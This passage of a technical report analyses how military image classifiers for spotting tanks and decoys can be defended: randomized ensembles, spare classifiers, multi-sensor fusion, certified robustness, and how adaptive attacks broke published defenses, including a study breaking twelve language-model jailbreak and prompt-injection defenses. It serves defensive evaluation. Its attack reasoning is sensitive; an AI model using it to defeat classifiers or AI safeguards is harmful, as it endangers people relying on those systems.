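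One captured module exposes every weapon that runs the same program, so the defender has to count engagements across all of them. Attack drones are especially exposed because they are designed to end their flights in enemy territory. If one launch in 100 leaves a readable module behind, the chance that at least one has been left for the enemy to recover is 63% after 100 launches and 95% after 300. An army that launches 1,000 attack drones a month reaches 100 launches in about three days.

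The defender can lower h by encrypting the program, or perhaps by choosing the classifier at random for each engagement, which makes decisions harder to learn from. The defender can also replace the classifier before the enemy has learned much. In the example, replacing it every 20 engagements would keep the average at 89% if each replacement made the enemy's knowledge worthless.

That condition may fail. In RAND's experiment, an attacker with the training data and the design but not the parameters still cut accuracy to 10%. A network retrained on mostly the same data would probably keep many of its predecessor's weaknesses. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge that defeats a spam filter would still help an attacker after the filter was retrained, but they did not answer the question. A defender can answer it for its own classifier by testing each new version against the attacks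 that worked on the old one.

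## Do randomized, combined or varied classifiers raise the guaranteed reliability?

In the tank game, choosing at random between two weak classifiers nearly doubled the success rate the defender could guarantee. A well-known attempt to get a similar gain from trained networks failed against the first proper attack. Using several classifiers raises guaranteed reliability only if they fail on different inputs, and it is easy to overestimate how much their failures differ.

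A defender who owns several classifiers can use them in four ways.

| Defense | What it hides from the enemy | How long it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one at random for each input | Which classifier will judge the next input | One decision, then there is a new draw |
| Average the scores of all of them | Nothing, once the enemy has a copy | – |
| Give different units different classifiers | Which classifier a particular drone carries | Until the enemy captures that drone or works it out from the drone's behavior |
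| Hold some in reserve | Everything about the spares | Until a spare goes into use or the enemy steals it |

Averaging the classifiers' scores hides nothing from the enemy, but it may still help because the enemy has to shift the combined score. Averaging also differs from a random draw when the classifiers disagree. Pinot and colleagues point out that a majority vote ignores the minority, while in a random draw each classifier always counts in proportion to its chance of being chosen.

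Random selection suits a small drone because it runs only one network per image. But the drone has to carry all the networks, so one captured drone can reveal the whole set. The guarantee still holds as long as the enemy can't predict which network will be picked, which they could do if the random-number generator started from the same value on every flight.

### When does a mix beat its best member?

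Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for an attacker who knows the classifiers and the odds but not the draw:

worst-case failure rate of the mix = average worst-case failure rate of its members − matching penny gap.

For a single input, the gap is the share of members that the attacker can fool with a change chosen for that member, minus the largest share that it can fool with one change, where each member is weighted by its probability of being used. Suppose the defender picks one of two classifiers by coin toss, and the attacker can fool either but needs a different change for each. The gap is then 100% − 50% = 50%. If one change fools both, the gap is zero.

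The mix is more reliable than its best member only if the average gap over all inputs exceeds the difference between the members' average failure rate and the best member's. Adding a weak classifier therefore makes the mix less reliable unless the changes that fool it are very different from those that fool the others.

In one of the paper's examples, half the inputs belong to one class and lie at a single point. The other half belong to a second class and are split equally among three points. Under attack, the best straight-line boundary fails on a third of the inputs, and two different lines achieve this rate. Choosing between them by coin toss reduces the failure rate to a quarter. The gain comes entirely from one of the three points, where the attacker can fool either line but not both at once.

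The gap is always zero when one classifier is a more cautious version of the other. If two detectors use the same score with different alarm thresholds, any change that hides a tank from the more sensitive detector also hides it from the less sensitive one. Switching between thresholds at random can protect a defender against an unknown prevalence, but not against disguises.

### Does the combination have to be random?

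With only two classes, it doesn't. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for every random mix there is a fixed combination with a worst-case failure rate at least as low. Suppose the classifiers only decide between "tank" and "not a tank", and the defender draws A 44% of the time and B 56% of the time. The mix's failure rate is then a weighted average of the rates of three fixed rules:

- raise an alarm if either classifier does (weight 44%)
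- follow B alone (weight 12%)
- raise an alarm only if both do (weight 44%).

An average can't be lower than every number in it, so at least one of these rules does at least as well as the mix. In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, with inputs on a line, choosing between two classifiers by coin toss reduced the failure rate under attack from 100% to 75%. Answering +1 only when both classifiers do would have reduced it to 50%.

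In the tank game, the "either" rule recognizes at least 85% of tanks whichever disguise the enemy chooses, compared with 56.4% for the mix, because B recognizes 85% of tanks in disguise 1 and A recognizes 90% of those in disguise 2. These figures leave out false alarms. If each classifier raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless objects, the "either" rule may do so on up to 4%, and a decoy has to fool only one of the two classifiers. The enemy may also be able to use both disguises on the same tank. If A then recognizes only 20% of tanks and B only 30%, the "either" rule recognizes between 30% and 50%, and the mix recognizes 25.6%.

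Pinot and colleagues proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mix does better. This seems to contradict Gnecco Heredia's result, but only Pinot's assumes an attacker who is penalized for changing inputs. A fixed combination has to run all its members on every image, so a random draw can still be the better choice where computing power is limited.

With more than two classes, a random mix of classifiers can beat every fixed classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an example that amounts to the following. Five types of vehicle, all equally common, form a ring. The enemy can make any two neighbors in the ring look identical, but not two types further apart. When a fixed classifier sees an input that could be either of two neighbors, it has to name one and so fails on the other.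 Any three types in the ring include two neighbors, so a fixed classifier can guarantee correct answers for at most two of the five types, a success rate of 40%. A classifier that picks between the two neighbors at random is right 50% of the time for every type.

In other arrangements the advantage approaches 50 percentage points. It can arise only if the data contain certain patterns, such as a ring of four or more types like the one above, or a group in which the enemy can make any two types look alike but not all of them at once. These patterns don't guarantee an advantage. In a ring of four equally common types, for example, a fixed classifier also reaches 50%. The theory covers simplified data with a finite number of possible inputs, so a defender can't use it to determine whether real tanks and trucks form such a pattern.

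### How a better attack undid a randomized defense

Pinot and colleagues also built a randomized defense. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on the images that fooled the first, and chose between the two at random. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the mix classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained pairs the same way and attacked them with both the earlier method and a new one. The table gives their accuracy when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255.

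| Type of network | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, earlier attack | Random pair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Every pair looked about 9 to 15 points better than the single network under the earlier attack, but was worse than it under the new attack. The same reversal occurred on three other image datasets.

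The earlier attack followed the slope of the two networks' average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for simple linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that the defender may not have. Suppose two classifiers have perpendicular boundaries, each at a distance of 1 from the image, and the attacker may make a change of length 1.2. A change aimed straight at one boundary crosses it and causes an error in half the draws. A change aimed halfway between the two moves only 0.85 towards each boundary and crosses neither, so a tester who relies on it wrongly concludes that the pair is safe.

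Strengthening the earlier attack did not reveal the mistake. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran it from ten random starting points, which normally makes it stronger, the ResNet-20 pair's measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%. Their own attack takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender draws most often. For each network, it changes the input in the direction of that network's nearest decision boundary and keeps the change only if the mix's accuracy does not rise.

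The odds of choosing each network help explain why the pairs did worse than a single network. The odds that looked best under the earlier attack chose the first network about 90% of the time. If the second network always failed under attack, a ResNet-20 pair would score about 0.9 × 45.7% = 41%, which is almost exactly its accuracy under the new attack, and the best policy was to use the first network every time.

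This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a good mix exists but not that a particular training method will find it. A later paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proposes a method that trains each new network against attacks on the whole mix, itself included, and then recalculates the odds of using each network. They report that it works against strong attacks that make small pixel changes. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), adjusts the networks, the odds and the attacks together, and proves that an idealized version of this procedure converges to an equilibrium. The procedure needs a loss with a smooth slope, so the equilibrium is strictly for that loss and not for the number of errors.

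### How to measure diversity

The number of classifiers in a mix is a poor guide to how well it will work. If each of N classifiers is equally likely to be used, and the enemy's best single change to the input fools m of them, the guaranteed success rate is 1 − m/N. Two classifiers that never fail together therefore guarantee 50%, while ten guarantee only 10% if one change can fool nine of them.

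It is more useful to measure transfer, which is how often an attack designed against one member of an ensemble fools another. In the radar simulation, reflectors optimized against AConvNet fooled AlexNet even more often than they fooled AConvNet, so adding AlexNet to AConvNet would give little protection.

Choosing at random among networks can be unreliable even when images designed to fool one network rarely fool another. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give networks different weaknesses. Each was right about 87% of the time on images designed to fool one of the others, and almost never on images designed to fool itself. A random draw among the three should therefore be right about 58% of the time when the attacker targets one of them. The earlier attack reduced the accuracy of the random draw to 43.4%, and the new one, which looks for a single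 change that fools several networks, reduced it to 14.9%.

A physical attack gave similar evidence. In the infrared tests, designing the insulated clothing against three detectors at once roughly tripled its success against a very different detector. A tester should therefore attack all the members at once and record the largest share of them that any single change can fool. This can still overstate the mix's reliability, because the search may miss the most effective change.

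### What repetition does to a guarantee of 56.4%

A guarantee for a single look can become much better or much worse over several looks, depending on which side needs only one success. Suppose a truck carrying weapons can try a guarded crossing five times and needs the classifier to miss it once. With a 56.4% chance of recognition each time and independent results, the chance of at least one miss is

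1 − 0.564^5 = 94.3%.

Now suppose five drones fly past a parked missile launcher, and the defender needs only one of them to recognize it. The chance of that is

1 − 0.436^5 = 98.4%.

Both figures are too high if errors repeat from one look to the next. A new draw can change the classifier, but the vehicle, the disguise and the light stay the same, so if B missed a vehicle a minute ago, it will probably miss it again. The table shows the effect on the 44:56 mix of A and B. In the middle row, each classifier always gives the same answer for the same vehicle, and the weaker one recognizes only vehicles that the stronger one also recognizes. The enemy uses whichever disguise suits it better.

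| How the five looks are related | At least one miss | At least one recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| New draw each time, but each classifier repeats its answer | 76.4% | 83.9% |
| One draw for all five looks, and the classifier repeats its answer | 43.6% | 56.4% |

When several drones look at the same vehicle and one recognition is enough, the defender can do better than a random draw by sending one drone with A and another with B. Whichever disguise the enemy uses, at least one of the drones then has a recognition rate of 85% or more. Under the assumptions of the middle row, two drones that draw at random would guarantee only about 71%, because they often end up with the same classifier. Sending one of each applies the "either" rule across two aircraft, so it also produces more false alarms.

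*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the attacker needs only one success and can submit the same input repeatedly. It calls the attacker's advantage the Nag Factor. If a randomized classifier is right with probability p on an input, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an input doesn't help the attacker.

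Randomized smoothing classifies an image by taking a vote over noisy copies of it. In one experiment, accuracy stayed the same however often the attacker tried, as long as the noise was fixed in advance. With fresh noise for each vote, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote used 100 copies.

The attacker in this comparison doesn't search for a better input. An attacker who does search can find an input that fools the fixed classifier and reuse it with certain success, as in Goodfellow's example of the repeated error. Random draws prevent that certainty but give a persistent attacker many chances at a partial success. Lucas and colleagues assume that the attacker can retry with little expense or risk. That assumption fits decoys better than tanks, which the enemy may lose on the first failed attempt.

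### Is the randomness doing the work?

Many defenses add random noise to the image instead of switching networks. Lucas and colleagues made three of these defenses deterministic by using the same noise every time, then attacked both versions with full knowledge of how they worked. For randomized smoothing, which classifies several noisy copies of the image and takes a vote, the two versions were about equally accurate with five or more copies. For a defense that uses an energy-based model to clean up the noisy image, the two versions had nearly identical accuracy.

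The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with an image-generating network. It scored 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Alternating among three did as well as random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. That is fair, but the 21-point drop doesn't support their broader claim that fixing the noise doesn't reduce robustness. The fixed version may just be easier to attack properly, in which case the 88% was too high.

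*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can fix a set of random noise patterns in advance and get a deterministic classifier whose performance under attack is close to the original randomized classifier's. The number of patterns needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. The paper also favors deterministic classifiers for critical decisions because the same input should always get the same label.

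Randomness also makes a defense harder to test. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a post on the security research blog cleverhans, reports that BaRT, a defense that applies random combinations of 25 image transformations, went three years before researchers broke it. A defender who fielded it in the meantime would have relied on an incorrect reliability figure. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* found that most such defenses have too little randomness to stop even standard attacks. They also face a trade-off, because a network that has learned to ignore the random changes gives nearly the same answer whatever the draw, so the randomness protects it less.

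### Spare classifiers and scrambled pixels

Switching to a spare classifier that the enemy hasn't seen turns a white-box attack back into a black-box one, but this helps only if old attacks don't transfer to the spare. Zhang and colleagues at RAND found that splitting the training data three ways to create spares made each one easier to attack.

Their figures give a rough estimate of when spares are worthwhile. A single classifier trained on all the data is 18% accurate until the enemy steals it and 8% accurate afterwards. If the defender notices each theft at once and switches to a spare, the split classifiers stay at 10 to 12%. The spares then give higher average accuracy only if the enemy would otherwise have the stolen classifier for more than 60 to 80% of the time. These accuracies are close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the estimate illustrates the trade-off but can't be applied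 to a real system.

The defender could instead train each spare on all the data, which avoids the loss of accuracy, but the spares would then probably share most of their weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues also tried scrambling the pixels of each image in a way that would be hard for the enemy to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the enemy knew about the network, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 percent because scrambling destroys the patterns among neighboring pixels that image networks look for. Every drone has to carry the secret scrambling rule, so the protection may end once the enemy captures a drone with the rule still readable.

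### Making the enemy fool several sensors

Combining different sensors is a more promising form of diversity because physics makes it hard for a single disguise to fool them all. Zhang and colleagues argue that a printed patch would not fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. They did not test this, but it follows because a printed pattern barely changes a radar echo.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for analyzing the same image at several scales, because patches often fail at the wrong size, as RAND's did. This is weaker protection than a second sensor, because the rescaled copies all contain the same patch and an enemy who knows the scales can optimize it for all of them together. They also suggest a single network that recognizes vehicles at the smallest possible scale, so that the enemy would need an enormous patch, perhaps as large as a football field.

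Two sensors can still fail together. In digital tests, patches designed for both visible light and infrared hid vehicles from each type of detector about 70% of the time. Ordinary concealment can also work, since a closed shed hides a tank from both a camera and an infrared sensor.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which no enemy chose the inputs. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. US accident investigators reported that a later version, which kept this record, would have prevented the collision.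 Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking each object over time instead of taking a vote at each moment.

The rule for combining the sensors determines how many of them the enemy has to fool. With three sensors, the numbers are as follows.

| The defender raises an alarm if | Sensors to fool to hide a tank | Sensors to fool to pass off a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports a target | 3 | 1 |
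| At least two report a target | 2 | 2 |
| All three report a target | 1 | 3 |

No rule is best against both disguises and decoys. RAND's study looked only at attempts to hide, which favors the first rule. But under that rule, a cheap foam decoy with a radar-reflecting lens would raise an alarm even if the camera clearly showed the foam. The defender can have an analyst review cases where the sensors disagree, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but an enemy could then fill the analyst's queue with objects that fool just one sensor.

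## Can worst-case reliability be measured?

Testers usually can't calculate a large neural network's worst-case reliability exactly, but they can set upper and lower limits on it. Reliability is no higher than the share of inputs on which an attack fails, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is reliable on those inputs. Reliability is at least the share of inputs covered by a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to the input alters the classifier's answer.

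Suppose testers take 1,000 images and allow every change below a fixed size. An attack causes errors on 300 of the images, and a proof-searching program shows that 500 others are safe. Worst-case reliability on these images is then between 50% and 70%. The remaining 200 may be safe, or a better attack might cause errors on them. Testing more images would estimate both limits more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the 20-point gap, because about a fifth of the new images would presumably stay undecided.

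Some verification programs find the exact answer, but their running time can grow exponentially (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Faster programs use approximations and fail to prove that some safe images are safe.

### Defenses that looked strong until someone attacked them properly

A weak attack can set the upper limit well above the true worst-case reliability. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers from one leading conference, all of which their designers claimed could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the defense.

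Seven of the nine defenses appeared strong because they hid the classifier's errors from the usual attacks. Most attacks find a harmful change by following the slope of the classifier's loss, and these defenses made the slope useless, for example by passing each image through a clean-up step that has no smooth slope. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real clean-up step but calculated the slope as if that step left the image unchanged. This slope is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. With this and two other techniques, they broke six defenses completely, leaving at most 9% accuracy, and one partly. The other two defenses both used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

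Designers then began to test their defenses with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defense. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen of the newer defenses they picked, cutting accuracy well below the published figures. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense and had not adapted it to their own. The successful attacks needed only known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test.

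Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in language models. They tested twelve defenses designed to stop prompts that draw out forbidden answers or covertly insert instructions. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, often after testing their defenses against a fixed list of old attacks.

| Work | What the defenses protect | Defenses tested | Defenses broken |
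|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Image classifiers | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Image classifiers (12) and speech recognition (1) | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Language models | 12 | 12, most of them in over 90% of attempts |

In total, 32 of 34 defenses broke at least partly. The researchers chose which defenses to attack, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how many published defenses would fail. The language-model figures also don't measure how often a target classifier fails.

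Computer programs have been much better than people at finding changes to images that fool a classifier, but people have done better at attacking language models. On a selected set of cases, an automated search against language models succeeded 69% of the time, while a large group of human attackers succeeded every time. Disguising a truck with nets, paint and scrap metal may be more like attacking a language model, so a test that uses only an optimizer could miss a disguise that an inventive soldier would try.

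Testers can at least check whether an attack is obviously too weak. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.
- Random search finds errors that the attack missed.
- An attack without inside knowledge does better than one with full knowledge.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even when it may change the image without limit.

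A perfect attack would show none of these signs. The first appeared in the radar reflector simulation, where giving the reflectors more freedom lowered the fooling rate. An attack that passes every check may still have missed the worst case.

### How a vote over noisy copies becomes a guarantee

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, is the most widely used way to get a lower limit for large networks. An ordinary classifier labels each copy after the defender has added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

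R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Length here means the sum-of-squares norm, with brightness running from 0 to 1. With noise of 0.5 and a 99% majority, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. (The full formula can give a larger R if the other votes are split among several classes.)

The proof works because the attacker can move the cloud of noisy copies but can't change how the underlying classifier answers at any given point. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small move can't lose many votes. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with all the errors on the far side. A change of length s then reduces the majority from p to

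Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves a majority of at least 91%, and a change of length 1.0 leaves at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a classifier's nearest error, which required assuming that the boundary was flat. The guarantee doesn't require that assumption, but it applies only to the vote, so a defender who fields the underlying classifier without the vote doesn't get it.

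### What the confidence level covers

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. If 9,900 of the copies get the same answer, testers can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 98.7%, which reduces the certified length from 1.16 to 1.11. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the certified length is no more than about 1.60.

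Each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. Over 10,000 images, the testers should expect at most about ten such mistakes.

Random sampling is valid here despite the enemy, because the defender draws the noise and the enemy can't influence it. The theorem then turns an average over noise into a statement about the worst change. But certifying one small photograph took Sun and colleagues about 14 seconds on a powerful graphics card. In the field, the vote can use fewer noisy copies, but even 100 would take about 0.14 seconds at that speed, which is too slow for every frame of a drone's video.

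### Why it doesn't cover nets, paint or decoys

A change of length 1 is small. According to Cohen and colleagues, it could alter 100 pixels by 25 steps on the usual scale of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. If a tank covers 100 by 100 pixels of a gray image and a net changes each pixel by 20% of the brightness range, the length of that change is 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, about 17 times the certified 1.16. The certificate gives no protection against a change that large, though the net may still fail to fool the classifier. The same calculation applies to paint. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that certified changes are typically smaller even than changes people can't see.

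A decoy falls outside the certificate for a different reason, since it isn't an altered image of a tank. If the classifier labels an image of a foam decoy "tank", a certificate for that image guarantees only that small changes to it won't correct the mistake.

To certify a classifier against camouflage nets, someone would have to describe mathematically every image a net could produce, from every angle and in every light. The proof would cover only the images included in that description.

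### How wide is the gap on a standard benchmark?

The best-documented figures are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the defended networks in RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each network against the same four attacks. The table shows its figures alongside those of Sun and colleagues for a smoothed classifier with noise of 0.25.

| Classifier | Limit on the change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
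|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust network in the ranking | Maximum norm of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| Average of 20 defended networks | Length 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | – |
| Smoothed classifier | Length 0.5 | 86.61% | – | 57.02% |

Accuracy on unaltered images is also an upper limit on worst-case reliability, because an attacker can leave an image alone. The smoothed classifier's worst-case reliability is therefore between 57% and 87%, and testing it with a good attack would probably lower the upper limit. A single network's accuracy under attack can never be below its certified accuracy, but the 19 points between 76.36% and 57.02% are only a rough guide to the usual gap between the two measures, because the figures come from different classifiers.

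A network rarely does well on both measures. Melis and colleagues explain that adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, while networks trained mainly for verification lose ordinary accuracy. Their training method combines the two approaches.

The top network's 75.28% may still be too high. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced the method behind that network and tested it on a smaller one. An attack adapted to the method lowered the smaller network's accuracy further than a standard attack did, although much of the method's benefit remained. The drop was more extreme in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), where random mixes of networks scored close to the best in the ranking under the ranking's standard attacks but had virtually no accuracy under adaptive ones. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized classifiers, but a designer who ran the same attack package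 independently on such a classifier could easily be misled.

Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize. Sun and colleagues measured this with one pretrained classifier.

| Noise | No change | Certified at length 0.5 | At length 1.0 | At length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 11.22% |
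| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 10.30% |

With noise of 0.25 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies changes only up to a length of about 0.80. The zeros in the first row mean that the method can't prove anything about longer changes, not that an attacker would always succeed with them.

These figures also give a crude lower limit for the 8/255 case. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, and changing each by up to 8/255 gives a change of length at most 1.74. A certificate for length 1.75 therefore covers all such changes, and the best classifier in Sun and colleagues' comparison had one for 8.83% of images. Methods designed for the maximum norm, such as Melis and colleagues', should certify more. Still, the 9% proven for one classifier is far below the 75% that attacks have failed to break for another.

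Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. The best undefended network classifies 99.5% of them correctly, and the most robust one makes about 13 times as many errors. Accuracy is lower on harder tasks, with or without an attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the defended networks averaged 66.61% on unaltered images and 32.12% under attack.

### What has the military measured?

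The public record contains no comparable figures for a fielded military classifier. DARPA gave this gap as its reason for starting the SABER program in 2025. The program's web page, *SABER*, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks are largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reports that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the AI system's inner workings.

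SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA told applicants that the program concentrates on software that classifies and detects things, not on language models. In the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the program's manager, Bastian (2025), said the team would first try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then try to make a drone fail its missions, with four experiments on each over nine months. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that the surroundings, the sensors and the data links are weak points as well as the model. A test of the classifier alone can therefore make the whole system look more reliable than it is.

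The program scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its speed without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C are all 0.6, so that R is 1.67. If the red team halves its preparation time, R rises to 2.0. That meets the plan's target of a 20% improvement by the third experiment, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The score makes sense for a program meant to improve the red team, but a reader interested in the vehicle needs to see P separately, along with the time and money spent preparing the attack.

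DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results by early December 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026 that includes field tests. If the planned schedule started with that contract, the first experiment on the ground vehicle took place around October.

### What does a test team's success rate mean?

Suppose a test team tries 100 disguises on a vehicle and the classifier misses it 30 times. If the trials are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 21% to 40%. This interval applies to further trials by the same team with the same budget, access to the classifier and methods.

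A test team's results can't be generalized to all enemies. A random sample of vehicles represents the vehicles it came from because chance decided which ones the testers picked, but test teams aren't a random sample of future enemies. NIST, the US standards institute, also stresses that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defenses, so an enemy may use a method that didn't exist when the test took place.

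The attack success rate can change a great deal even when the classifier stays the same. Nasr and colleagues' attack on one language-model defense succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with that knowledge. The search method also made a large difference in the radar reflector simulation, and an even larger one for the simulated humanoid robot.

A team also learns as it works, so its trials are often not independent. If it fails 90 times and then finds a disguise that works ten times in a row, its overall success rate is 10%, but its next attempt will very likely succeed.

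If the team never succeeds in 100 independent trials, the rule of three puts its chance of success below about 3% per trial. That is useful evidence of how the classifier would perform against enemies who resemble the team and have no more time or money. It is much weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform against an army in which many units experiment at once, because only one of them has to find a working disguise and tell the others. If each of ten units has an independent 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.
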